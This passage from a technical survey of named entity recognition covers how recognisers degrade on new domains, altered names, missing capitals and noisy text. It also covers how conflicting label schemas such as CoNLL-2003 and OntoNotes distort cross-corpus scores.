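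The last row shows an encouraging result for a single model trained on all the corpora. It came within 7 points of the specialised models on four of the five test sets shown, and within 8 on WNUT-17. One network can handle quite different kinds of text if it has labelled examples of each.

### A hundred labelled sentences

*CrossNER* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset for the common situation in which an organisation can label about a hundred sentences but not 14,000. It contains Wikipedia sentences on politics, natural science, music, literature and artificial intelligence. Each field has 100 or 200 sentences for training and about 1,000 for development and testing. Each also has its own set of 9 to 17 entity types. In music, for instance, a recogniser must distinguish songs from albums, and musical artists from other people.

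They fine-tuned BERT on the small training sets alone, and also on CoNLL-2003 first and the small sets afterwards.

| Field | Target sentences only | CoNLL-2003 first |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Natural science | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| Music | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| Literature | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 50.4 | 58.9 |
| Average | 61.4 | 64.9 |

Adding 14,000 sentences of labelled news to the one or two hundred labelled sentences from the target field raised scores by 3.5 points on average. The news data helped more when target labels were very scarce. In music, it added around 10 points when the target training set had 40 sentences or fewer. Continuing BERT's pretraining on unlabelled text from the target field helped about as much as the news data, and using both brought the average score to 69.6.

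Training on CoNLL-2003 first could also lower scores. In music, it raised the F1 for songs from 26.6 to 42.0 but reduced the F1 for musical artists from 80.7 to 76.8 and for bands from 71.7 to 68.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the drops to the first round of training, because a model that has learned to label every singer PERSON tends to keep doing so.

Scores on CrossNER have risen a good deal since. *Mitigating Entity Type Confusion in Cross-Domain NER via Multidimensional Quantification* (Wang, Wu and Jin, 2026) reports an average of 81.8 with CoNLL-2003 as the source corpus. For each name, a larger language model, GPT-4o-mini, generates reasons why the name belongs to one type and not to the type most easily confused with it. The recogniser, a text-generating model called Flan-T5, then takes the sentence and this reasoning as input. Starting from tweets instead of Reuters news gave 80.9,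 so the choice of source corpus now makes less than a point of difference.

They also scored the smaller version of Flan-T5 with and without types, averaging here over the five fields:

| Flan-T5-base | F1, boundaries only | F1, boundaries and type |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 84.0 | 69.4 |
| With GPT-4o-mini's reasoning | 87.0 | 80.4 |

Without reasoning, the model found most of the names but lost almost 15 points by mislabelling them. For example, it labelled Slayer's album *Reign in Blood* as a song. Reasoning recovered more than half of those points but improved the boundaries only slightly. The list of types transfers worst, which agrees with XLM-R's results on WNUT-17. Reasoning also increased the processing time per text from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds.

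### Newer models and other languages

Most recent tests of fine-tuned recognisers on a new kind of text, without further training on it, are in languages other than English. They show that scores still drop with modern encoders. *YoNER* (2026) tested recognisers for Yorùbá, a West African language, after fine-tuning them on news. The best, an encoder pretrained on African languages, scored as follows.

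| Yorùbá text | F1 |
|---|---|
| News | 88.0 |
| Wikipedia | 77.9 |
| Bible | 77.2 |
| Blogs | 59.1 |
| Films | 50.7 |

Blogs and films also have the fewest labelled names, so their scores are less certain. The general multilingual encoders, including XLM-R, transferred worst.

*Konooz* (2025) tested existing Arabic recognisers on ten subject areas and found drops of 29% to 38%, with a best score of 63%. Two of the recognisers did best on history. Their training data came from a Palestinian archive of modern history and cultural heritage, and the history texts were the closest to that data by a statistical measure of distance. Neither study reports a second baseline for these figures, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from transfer and how much from harder text.

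*NER-D* (Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so for German, with 13 datasets from nine fields, including law, medicine and archaeology. Without any training on the target data, small open models scored lower than a prompted commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, on six of the 13 datasets. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, the small models scored much higher than it. Labelled examples from the target data are still worth having in late 2026, even for a user who could call a much larger model.

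## Tests with altered names, missing capitals and noisy text

When a recogniser trained on Reuters news does badly on tweets, the names, spelling, capitals, topics and labelling rules have all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the score which of them caused the errors. An altered test set changes only one of them. Researchers take the benchmark's test sentences, make one change, such as replacing every person's name or removing every capital letter, and run the same recogniser on both versions. The rest of the text and most of the wrong gold labels stay the same, so the difference between the two scores should come from the change. The gold labels carry over to the altered sentences, so these tests need no new annotation.

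The method depends on the change really affecting only one thing, and several of the tests below fall short of that.

### Names from other countries

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced the names of people in the CoNLL-2003 test set with names from the 15 most populous countries. They made 20 full names per country from lists of common names. For each name, they produced a version of the test set in which every person has that name, then averaged the 20 scores for each country. They also made a second list for the United States of difficult names, which includes Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

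The table gives F1 for persons only, counted per token, so the figures are not comparable with strict F1.

| Person names | GloVe | GloVe + letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| United States, difficult | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
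| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

Nearly all the loss is in recall. With Vietnamese names, BERT's precision stayed at 98% but recall fell from 98.1% to 84.2%, so it missed about one name word in six. A bank that used it to find customers in its correspondence would, without warning, miss many Vietnamese customers.

Country averages hide large differences between names. The GloVe tagger scored only 37.8 on "Trinity Washington" and 37.9 on "My On", which suggests that names that look like English words or places are part of the problem.

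Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the names of people, places and organisations together. BERT fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese ones, while the GloVe tagger fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6. Indian person names alone had not hurt either tagger, so the place and organisation names probably caused most of the drop with Indian names. The GloVe tagger often missed obvious clues, for example labelling the newspaper *Tien Phong* as a person although the word "newspaper" came directly before it.

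Some of the altered sentences are strange, though. In one football report, the Indian city of Dhanbad replaces Japan and keeps its location label, producing "Dhanbad began the defence of their Asian Cup title". CoNLL labels cities that stand for teams as organisations, so a recogniser that labelled Dhanbad ORG would arguably be right but would be marked wrong.

### Three ready-made libraries on OntoNotes

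In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) tested three popular software libraries, spaCy, Stanza and Spark NLP, on OntoNotes. The spaCy model is a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Stanza and Spark NLP use recurrent networks, with BERT vectors in Spark NLP's case. They made six altered test sets. In one, they renamed every person "Dodo". For the others, they used Faker, a program that generates made-up names for a chosen country. The table gives F1 for only the entity type whose names were replaced.

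| Replacement | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons, original | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| "Dodo" | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| American names | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Indian names | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Indian women's names | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Thai women's names | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Countries and cities, original | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Irish places | 68.4 | 73.5 | 68.8 |

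Most of this does not show in the overall F1. Thai names lowered it by only 2 to 3 points, and even the Irish place names lowered it by only 7 to 8.

Surprisingly, Irish places lowered scores more than Thai names did. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that the libraries had memorised more places than people, since 76% of the words in the test set's country and city names also occur in the training names, against 61% for persons. The way they built the new names may also have contributed. When the original had several words, as "New York" does, they replaced every word after the first with a generated place-name ending, so the result may not resemble any real place.

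They also retrained the libraries on ten random divisions of OntoNotes into training, development and test sentences. Scores ranged from 89.6 to 90.4 for Spark NLP, 87.8 to 89.1 for Stanza and 88.0 to 92.2 for spaCy. Each range is wider than the half-point gap between the three libraries on the standard split, so their order there means little. The random splits should make the test easier, though, because the researchers shuffled single sentences and parts of one document can therefore land in both training and test data.

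Scores by genre show how much the libraries rely on labelled examples of each kind of text. The "all" columns below give scores for the ready-made models, which were trained on every genre, and the "news" columns give scores for models the researchers trained only on news and magazines.

| Genre | Stanza, all | Stanza, news | spaCy, all | spaCy, news | Spark NLP, all | Spark NLP, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
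| News and magazines | 90.4 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Broadcast conversation | 88.4 | 78.6 | 88.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 78.8 |
| Web | 81.2 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Telephone | 76.7 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 51.6 | 78.4 | 63.1 |

When trained only on news, Stanza and Spark NLP lost about 5 points on web text, 9 or 10 on broadcast conversation and 10 to 15 on telephone calls. The spaCy figures are less trustworthy, because spaCy lost 8 points even on news and the paper gives two scores for its ready-made version on broadcast conversation, the higher being 91.6. Telephone calls remained hard even for models trained on them, which did not score much better than Chiu and Nichols' network did in 2015.

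### Names chosen because recognisers misread them

The largest losses come from Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, who altered every type of name in OntoNotes. They built the new test set like this:

1. Link each name to its entry in Wikidata and look up its narrow class. Beijing, for instance, is a "big city".
2. Collect other members of that class, such as Bari. (For persons, they combined first names and surnames at random.)
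3. Show each candidate name to the recognisers by itself, as a one-word or few-word sentence, and keep only those that they get wrong.
4. Put a randomly chosen survivor in place of the original name.

They also made a version with altered context, using BERT to generate substitutes for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They skipped BERT's 100 most likely substitutes to get unusual wording, and picked sentences that lowered the score of their weakest recogniser.

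| Recogniser | Original | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Step 3 guarantees a good part of the drop from 92.4 to 58.5, because the test contains only names that the recognisers had already failed on. The test measures how often the surrounding sentence helps a recogniser get these names right. Its scores can't be used to estimate how often a recogniser will fail on the names in an ordinary document.

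Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers memorise names instead of reasoning from context, because new names lowered scores far more than new context did. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two changes may not be equally severe. The ranking of the recognisers is better evidence. RoBERTa lost 31% of its score to the new names and the network without pretraining lost 52%, the same order as in the cross-corpus results.

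Training RoBERTa on extra sentences in which random letters replaced the letters of each name raised its score on the new names only slightly, from 63.4 to 66.3.

### How far the context alone goes

If a name gives no information, a recogniser has to rely on the rest of the sentence. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) created this situation in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* by replacing names with random strings of words in both the training and test text. In one version, each name always gets the same string, so Putin is "the united" everywhere. This removes what they call name regularity, the inner pattern of names such as first name plus surname, but a model can still memorise the strings. In the other version, every mention gets a new string, so memorising doesn't help either.

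They used the ACE 2005 corpus, which also labels pronouns and phrases like "the president". CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes label only names, so when a name looks like ordinary words, nothing in the sentence distinguishes it from an unlabelled phrase in the same position.

| Version | F1 of BERT, all mentions | Precision, unseen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| One random string per name | 62.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 |
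| New random string per mention | 51.6 | 49.4 | 54.0 |

So context alone was enough for an F1 of about 52, which makes it hard to believe that performance comes purely from memorisation.

Lin, Lu and colleagues also infer from the two right-hand columns that frequent repetition of names in training stops a model from learning the context properly. Their evidence is that scores on unseen mentions are higher in the last row. The figures don't establish this, because "unseen" evidently covers every mention in the last row, including common ones, but only the rarer ones in the row above. The last row's precision of 49.4 and recall of 54.0 give an F1 of 51.6, exactly the score for the whole test set.

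Their experiment on training size is more useful in practice. They kept all the names but reduced the variety of sentences around them, and found that about 30% of the original sentences were enough for persons, organisations and countries. Someone with a small budget could therefore label a moderate number of sentences and take more names from existing lists.

### Missing capitals

English marks most names with a capital letter, and a recogniser trained on edited text learns to rely on capitals. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, lowercased the whole CoNLL-2003 test set. The F1 of their tagger, a recurrent network with ELMo vectors, fell from 92.45 to 34.46.

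They then tried several ways of preparing the text, some of which use a truecaser, a program that guesses where capitals belong. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021) repeated the experiment in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, using a similar tagger with GloVe vectors but without ELMo. In the table, "normal" and "lower" describe the test text before any preparation.

| Preparation | Mayhew, normal | Mayhew, lower | Kuster, normal | Kuster, lower |
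|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.45 | 34.46 | 90.63 | 81.47 |
| Lower-case all training and test text | 89.32 | 89.32 | 89.72 | 89.72 |
| Train on both versions of every sentence | 91.67 | 89.31 | 90.10 | 88.65 |
| Lower-case half the training sentences | 91.68 | 89.05 | 90.84 | 89.54 |
| Truecase the test text only | 82.93 | 82.93 | 80.89 | 80.89 |
| Truecase training and test text | 90.25 | 90.25 | 88.43 | 88.43 |

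A tagger trained on text without capitals scored 89.32, 3 points below the usual result, so capitals themselves account for only about 3 points of the loss here. The other 55 points come from training a tagger on text with capitals and testing it on text without them. Training on a mix of both removes nearly all of that 55-point loss and lowers the score on normal text by less than a point.

Kuster's tagger scored 81 on the same lower-cased text, so the score of 34 shouldn't be taken as typical of recognisers in general. Kuster and colleagues have no firm explanation for the gap. ELMo is an obvious possible cause, because it was trained on capitalised text.

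Mayhew and colleagues also tried the mixed training on 3,580 real tweets, ignoring entity types, and F1 rose from 58.6 to 66.1. In the replication, F1 fell from 33.2 to 31.3. All the Twitter scores were at least 25 points lower than in the original, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way that neither paper identifies.

Some corpora are lower-case to begin with, such as the ACE broadcast news on which the Stanford recogniser scored zero after training on OntoNotes newswire. In the same test, Augenstein and colleagues got an F1 of zero from CRFSuite and 10.4 from SENNA. The text was hard, but the mismatch in capitals caused the zeros. After training on only 1,410 mentions from ACE's own broadcast news, Stanford scored 41.6, CRFSuite 31.9 and SENNA 51.0.

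Strong taggers still make such mistakes on the ordinary CoNLL test set. All three taggers that Rueda and colleagues examined marked all of "CITY OF HARTFORD" in a headline, where the gold label covers only "HARTFORD", and missed the lower-case "world wide web".

### Transcripts, scans and broken sentences

Speech recognisers often produce text with neither capitals nor punctuation. *Improving Vietnamese Named Entity Recognition from Speech* (2020) describes a system that restores both with a separate model before it looks for names. Mayhew's results suggest that it helps to run the training text through the same restoration step. Using a truecaser on only the test text gave an F1 of 82.9, while using one on both the training and test text gave 90.3. However, restoration can't correct a name that the speech recogniser transcribed wrongly.

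Scanning errors can cause a problem that strict F1 may not reveal. If a scanner reads "Baghdad" as "Baghdacl" and the recogniser still marks the word as a location, the mention counts as correct, but a program that looks up "Baghdacl" in a list of cities will find nothing.

The benchmarks also supply text already divided into words and sentences, though with some errors. Besides the broken headlines in the CoNLL-2003 test set, Rueda and colleagues repaired 27 tokens with a misplaced hyphen, such as "SKIING-GOETSCHL", and five in which words had run together, such as "JosepGuardiola". A recogniser that gives one tag per token can't mark "GOETSCHL" as a name without including "SKIING". They corrected these faults together with the wrong labels, so the rise in scores doesn't show how much the faults alone had lowered them. The effect can't have been large in this corpus, since there were fewer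 than 110 such repairs against 5,648 mentions. A long scanned document could easily contain more faults of this kind.

### Have newer models fixed this?

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, repeated several of these tests with large language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, alongside a fine-tuned BERT and two other smaller models. GPT-4o made small changes to Wikipedia sentences from a corpus called Few-NERD, about 100 sentences for each of 17 kinds of change, and people checked the results. The researchers measured instability as

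$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

where $o_i$ and $m_i$ are the model's F1 on sentence $i$ before and after the change. Gains count as instability too, on the reasoning that a model which succeeds only after a rewording still depends on the wording.

For NER, the most revealing change was to replace names with ones from regions that tend to be underrepresented in training text, such as Africa and Central Asia. Every model still did better with some regions than with others. But in most cases the new names were easier to recognise than the originals, whereas BERT had done worse with Vietnamese names.

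Evidence from 2026 on capitals and typing errors comes mostly from tasks other than NER. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean text, lower-casing caused no measurable loss. Typing errors caused the largest and most variable losses, and Qwen2-7B, which had the best score on clean text, lost almost nine times as much as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy typing errors in French lowered the accuracy of six models by 0.9 to 4.0 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, lost about as much as open models when words in its input changed.

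These results may underestimate how much misspellings harm NER. A request to play music is still clear with one word misspelt, because the other words carry the meaning, but in NER the misspelt word may be the name itself. Typing errors affect some tasks much more than others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that they hardly affected some models' judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, but clearly lowered scores on mathematical problems.

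### Do artificial changes resemble real errors?

Some of these altered tests resemble real-world text. Millions of people have the names on Agarwal's lists, and a lower-cased test set looks much like raw speech-recogniser output. The zeros on ACE's broadcast news also show that text with no capitals occurs outside the laboratory.

The changes are too uniform for other kinds of text. *Experiments to Improve Named Entity Recognition on Turkish Tweets* (2014) cites a set of Turkish tweets in which about 25% of the names lacked proper capitals. A test that removes every capital exaggerates the damage in such text and leaves out tweets in which people capitalise whole words for emphasis. Real faults also occur together. A bad scan damages letters, line breaks and capitals on the same page, and the losses from separate tests may not add up to the loss from all these faults combined.

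Replacing names can also make a sentence implausible, and a recogniser may then fail because of that. Agarwal and colleagues considered this possibility for their odd pairings of nationality and name. Their tagger still recognised Indian and Vietnamese names after the word "German", and they doubt that it had learned enough about the world for the mismatch to affect it. This argument is reasonable for a GloVe tagger from 2020 but weaker for a large language model, which may well have learned facts that an altered sentence contradicts, such as that Dhanbad has never won the Asian Cup.

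Tests with artificial noise can also underestimate how hard real text is. Across six tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues found that fluent changes of style or grammar disrupted models more than flipped letters did, and that larger models had become more robust only to surface changes such as misspellings. A recogniser that does well on tests with misspellings could therefore still struggle with chat logs, where people also structure sentences differently.

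## When two corpora label the same text differently

A recogniser can find every name in a text, classify each one sensibly and still score badly if the gold labels follow a different schema from the one it learned. Places show this most clearly. In *Beyond Boundaries*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT-based tagger on CoNLL-2003 and tested it on OntoNotes, then did the reverse, scoring only the LOC type, which exists in both corpora.

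| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 for LOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | 4.64 | 65.05 | 8.66 |
| OntoNotes | CoNLL-2003 | 64.52 | 1.20 | 2.35 |

In CoNLL-2003, LOC covers places of all kinds. OntoNotes labels countries, states and cities GPE and uses LOC only for other places, mainly seas and mountain ranges. The tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 therefore marked countries and cities as LOC, and about 95% of its locations counted as wrong against the OntoNotes labels. The tagger trained on OntoNotes labelled names like "New Zealand" and "Minnesota" GPE, so it matched almost none of the LOC labels in the CoNLL gold data. Neither score is a good measure of how well the taggers recognise places.

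### The two schemas side by side

| In the text | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | PER | PERSON |
| Companies, agencies, institutions | ORG | ORGANIZATION |
| Countries, states, cities | LOC | GPE |
| Seas, mountain ranges | LOC | LOCATION |
| Bridges, roads, buildings | LOC | FACILITY |
| Airports | LOC, or ORG in CleanCoNLL | FACILITY |
| "Italian", "Republican" | MISC | NORP |
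| Wars, hurricanes, sports events | MISC | EVENT |
| Titles of books and songs | MISC | WORK OF ART |
| Named vehicles, weapons, foods | MISC | PRODUCT |
| Laws, languages | MISC | LAW, LANGUAGE |
| Dates, times, money, other numbers | No label | Seven types |
| "The" before a name | Outside the mention | Outside by rule, often inside in practice |
| "President" before a name | Outside the mention | Outside the mention |

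The OntoNotes types come from the release notes by Weischedel and colleagues. MISC, the catch-all type in CoNLL-2003, is harder to define. *GPT-NER* (2023), a paper on prompting language models to find names, describes it as covering events, nationalities, products and works of art.

Six OntoNotes types thus correspond to MISC and three to LOC. A program can convert OntoNotes labels to CoNLL labels by merging types, but converting them back would require someone to reread the text, because a MISC label doesn't record whether the name refers to a war or a novel.

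The line between NORP and GPE causes relatively little trouble. According to a guide to entity types from BBN, one of the organisations behind OntoNotes, it depends on the form of the word, so "American" is a nationality and "America" is a GPE, whatever the context. CoNLL-2003 separates MISC from LOC in much the same way.

Labelled examples are more informative about entity boundaries than the written guidelines, because a recogniser learns from the labels. In the CoNLL training fragment "the Russian Duma", the annotators marked "Russian" and "Duma" but not "the". The OntoNotes annotators often included "the" in entities, despite their guidelines.

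Job titles cause little conflict. In "Serbian President Slobodan Milosevic", a CoNLL-2003 example that Rücker and Akbik discuss, "President" is not part of any mention. BBN's guide likewise marks "Chairman" as a description separate from the name. Other titles need more care. Maekawa (2018), which slightly adapts version 14.0 of the OntoNotes guidelines, leaves out "Mr." and "Dr." but includes "Jr." and royal titles, and it counts "Queen" and "Sir" as royal titles.

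### One sentence scored three times

A recogniser trained on OntoNotes might be scored against CoNLL-2003 labels on this invented sentence: "On Monday Anna Weber of the Red Cross told 40 Austrian medics in Glasgow that Kingston Bridge would close for Euro 2028." The recogniser will have learned the OntoNotes annotators' habit of including "the" in names.

| Words | CoNLL-style gold labels | OntoNotes-style output |
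|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | DATE |
| Anna Weber | PER | PERSON |
| (the) Red Cross | ORG, without "the" | ORGANIZATION, with "the" |
| 40 | None | CARDINAL |
| Austrian | MISC | NORP |
| Glasgow | LOC | GPE |
| Kingston Bridge | LOC | FACILITY |
| Euro 2028 | MISC | EVENT |

The recogniser's output is correct under its own labelling rules. But even if the scorer treats PERSON and PER as the same type, and matches the other label names in the same way, only Anna Weber counts as correct.

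The second row of the next table maps GPE and FACILITY to LOC, maps NORP and EVENT to MISC, and drops dates and numbers. The last row also removes "the" from the start of every mention.

| Scoring | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 1 | 7 | 5 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Types mapped | 5 | 1 | 1 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Types mapped, boundaries aligned | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

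Most of the loss here comes from the type names. Dropping only the date and the number would raise F1 from 14.3 to 16.7, and removing only "the" would raise it to 28.6. Ordinary news has fewer conflicts per sentence than this example, so the loss there is usually smaller.

Mapping can also hide real mistakes. If the recogniser had labelled Kingston Bridge as a GPE, as though it were a town, the mapping would have changed the label to LOC, which would have scored as correct.

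### How researchers convert the labels

Researchers who test across corpora have to choose how to map the labels, and their mappings differ. The table compares two mappings from the cross-corpus experiments with the one in *OpenNER 1.0*, which offers a second version of its datasets reduced to three core types.

| OntoNotes type | Taillé and colleagues | Augenstein and colleagues | *OpenNER 1.0*, core types |
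|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON, ORGANIZATION | PER, ORG | PER, ORG | PER, ORG |
| GPE, LOCATION | LOC | LOC | LOC |
| FACILITY | Apparently dropped | LOC | LOC |
| NORP, LANGUAGE | MISC | Dropped | Dropped |
| EVENT, PRODUCT, WORK OF ART, LAW | Apparently dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Dates and numbers | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Taillé and colleagues say only which OntoNotes types they merged into LOC and MISC. They appear to have dropped events and titles. In their converted OntoNotes test set, 93% of MISC mentions exactly repeat a name from the training data, which would be surprising if MISC included many book titles.

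These choices affect the score of even a recogniser that makes no mistakes. Suppose we reverse the roles in the Glasgow sentence and score a recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003 against OntoNotes gold labels, with "the" removed. The recogniser marks all six names.

| Conversion of the gold labels | TP | FP | FN | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taillé and colleagues, as read above | 4 | 2 | 0 | 80.0 |
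| Augenstein and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Taillé's conversion removes the gold labels for Kingston Bridge and Euro 2028 but leaves the names in the sentence. The recogniser still marks both, as it was trained to, and each counts as a false positive. Augenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by removing MISC from the training data too, so their recognisers never learned to mark "Austrian" or "Euro 2028".

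Events and laws alone could give a CoNLL-trained tagger as many as 103 false positives on the OntoNotes test set. Some of the transfer loss that Taillé and colleagues measured may therefore come from their label conversion.

Augenstein's conversion merges GPE and FACILITY into LOC because most of the study's corpora do not separate them. CleanCoNLL labels an airport as an organisation, so a recogniser that correctly labels one as an OntoNotes facility would still be wrong on CleanCoNLL after conversion. The ACE corpus marks both the head of a mention and its longer extent, and the conversion uses the extent. A recogniser trained on another corpus to mark only the core name would therefore fail a strict match, which may have lowered the scores on ACE.

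For these reasons, published transfer scores are hard to compare even when two papers name the same pair of corpora. Their averages may differ in whether they include nationalities, which are easy because they repeat so often. A paper can also leave part of its label conversion unstated. *DANSK and DaCy 2.6.0* (2024), a study of Danish NER, tested models with CoNLL's four types on a corpus with OntoNotes-style labels. It describes the two schemas as "radically different" and mapped GPE to LOC "in an attempt to make the test more accurate".

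### Merging types and scoring boundaries separately

The easiest remedy is to merge the conflicting entity types. Goh and Mueller (2026) did this in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* when cleaning a set of financial documents for testing language models. The original annotators had labelled geographic names inconsistently, so Goh and Mueller combined geopolitical entities and locations into one type. They also removed five other fields as ambiguous or overlapping.

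Converting corpora to a shared set of labels loses detail. The core version of *OpenNER 1.0* keeps about 1 million of 2.8 million mentions. An aid agency that needs to tell a closed bridge from the city around it can't use a recogniser that labels both LOC.

Fewer types also make the task slightly easier, so scores before and after a merger are not comparable. When the *OpenNER 1.0* researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and language, the average F1 rose with all three encoders after they reduced the types:

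| Encoder | All original types | Three core types |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| Glot500 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| mBERT | 74.4 | 75.7 |

Merging entity types doesn't resolve differences in where corpora mark an entity's boundaries or in how they use the same type. The researchers warn that some corpora label a company LOC when a sentence is about its physical site, while others always label it ORG. They suspect that such differences limited the performance of the single model they trained on all the datasets. That model often helped languages with little data, but a separate model did better for many better-resourced languages.

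Another option is to report separate figures for boundaries and types. In the original Glasgow example, five of the eight spans in the raw output match gold spans exactly, which gives a boundary F1 of 71.4. Only one of those five has the right type before mapping, and all five do afterwards. From these two figures, a user can see that the recogniser finds most of the names and that the list of types is the main problem.

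The boundary score still counts "Monday", "40" and "the Red Cross" as errors, though.

### Learning which types correspond

When a new corpus has a dozen unfamiliar types, a model can help to work out the mapping. Bao and Yang (2024), in *Label Alignment and Reassignment with Generalist Large Language Model*, did this for the specialised Wikipedia sentences of CrossNER:

1. Fine-tune a text-generating model, Flan-T5, on CoNLL-2003.
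2. Run it on the labelled training sentences of the new corpus.
3. For each new type, count which CoNLL types its names received, and choose the most common. If the model labels most musicians PER, "musician" belongs under PER. Types that it fails to recognise go under MISC.
4. Fine-tune the model again on the new corpus, this time to output both types for each name, first the general one and then the specific one.

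If $s$ is the general type, $t$ the specific one, $m$ the span of a name and $x$ the sentence, this splits the decision in two:

$$P(s, t, m \mid x) = P(s, m \mid x) \cdot P(t \mid s, m, x)$$

The model can learn the first factor from all the labelled news, but the second only from the small new corpus. Bao and Yang found that the second was usually weaker, so they added an optional step in which GPT-3.5 picks the specific type from a multiple-choice list of the types under the general type.

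With the larger Flan-T5, the average F1 was 71.0 without GPT-3.5 and 72.9 with it. The best earlier method in the comparison had reached 72.3. Adding GPT-3.5 raised the score by 5 points in politics but lowered it by 3.5 in science, evidently because it applied the scientific categories differently from the annotators.

The mapping allows each new type only one counterpart, so it can't represent a rule such as "airports are LOC, except when they employ people", and a majority vote would hide the exceptions. It also needs labelled sentences from the new corpus. In one experiment, Bao and Yang used labels from ChatGPT instead and still reached an F1 of 61.6, but the mapping then depends on how ChatGPT applies the types, which may differ from how the user would.

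### Putting the rules in the prompt

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) argue in *GoLLIE* that the name of an entity type doesn't define it. In ACE 2005, for example, the person type includes pronouns. Human annotators who switch to a new corpus read its guidelines, and the researchers trained a language model to do something similar.

Each prompt to GoLLIE contains the schema as Python code. Every entity type is a class, with its definition in a comment and a few typical names as examples. The model outputs a list of mentions in the same code format.

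Just adding guidelines to a prompt didn't work well at the time. GPT-3.5 scored around 20 in music and politics when prompted with them. Sainz and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's strong prior idea of what a label means, so they designed the training to make that idea less useful. They shuffled the types, left some out at random, paraphrased the definitions and varied the examples. In some prompts they replaced a type's name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1", so the model could learn its meaning only from the definition.

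The guidelines made almost no difference on the corpora GoLLIE was trained on. It scored 92.8 on CoNLL-2003 and 83.4 on OntoNotes, while the same model without guidelines scored 92.9 and 83.4. That makes sense, since the model can already learn the rules from thousands of labelled sentences, so any benefit has to come on schemas it hasn't seen.

Yang and colleagues tested this on seven Chinese datasets held out of training. They compared prompts containing expert-written guidelines for each entity type with prompts containing three labelled examples.

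| Model | Type names only | With guidelines | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 52.5 | 56.5 | 58.4 |
| Trained on standardised labels | 57.9 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

Guidelines added about 4 points to each model's score, and three examples added slightly more. Someone with a new schema may therefore gain more from spending an hour labelling a few sentences than writing definitions. Guidelines are also often missing. When Sainz and colleagues couldn't find any for a dataset, they had experts infer the rules from its labels.

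### A shared list of types

The "standardised labels" in that table come from Yang and colleagues, who tried to remove the conflicts before training. They collected 54 English and Chinese datasets and looked for entity types with similar names but different meanings. They trained a tagger on one dataset and tested it on another, as with LOC above, and treated a low F1 as a warning that the meanings might differ. They also used a program to search for names, such as "Belgium", that had different labels in different datasets.

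Four students with annotation experience then spent about 80 hours in all renaming the types, without relabelling any sentences. They split names that covered several meanings, so the final list of more than 400 types includes "Location", "Geo-Political entity" and "Location (w/o Country)". Pronouns and phrases like "a hunter", which some corpora label as persons, came under "General Mention of Person".

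The trained model, B2NER, averaged 65.1 on English and Chinese datasets it hadn't seen, compared with 60.5 without the renaming. Adding the name of the source dataset to each training prompt, instead of renaming the types, gave 58.8. Including the name lets a model learn each corpus's labeling conventions separately, which doesn't help on a corpus it wasn't trained on.

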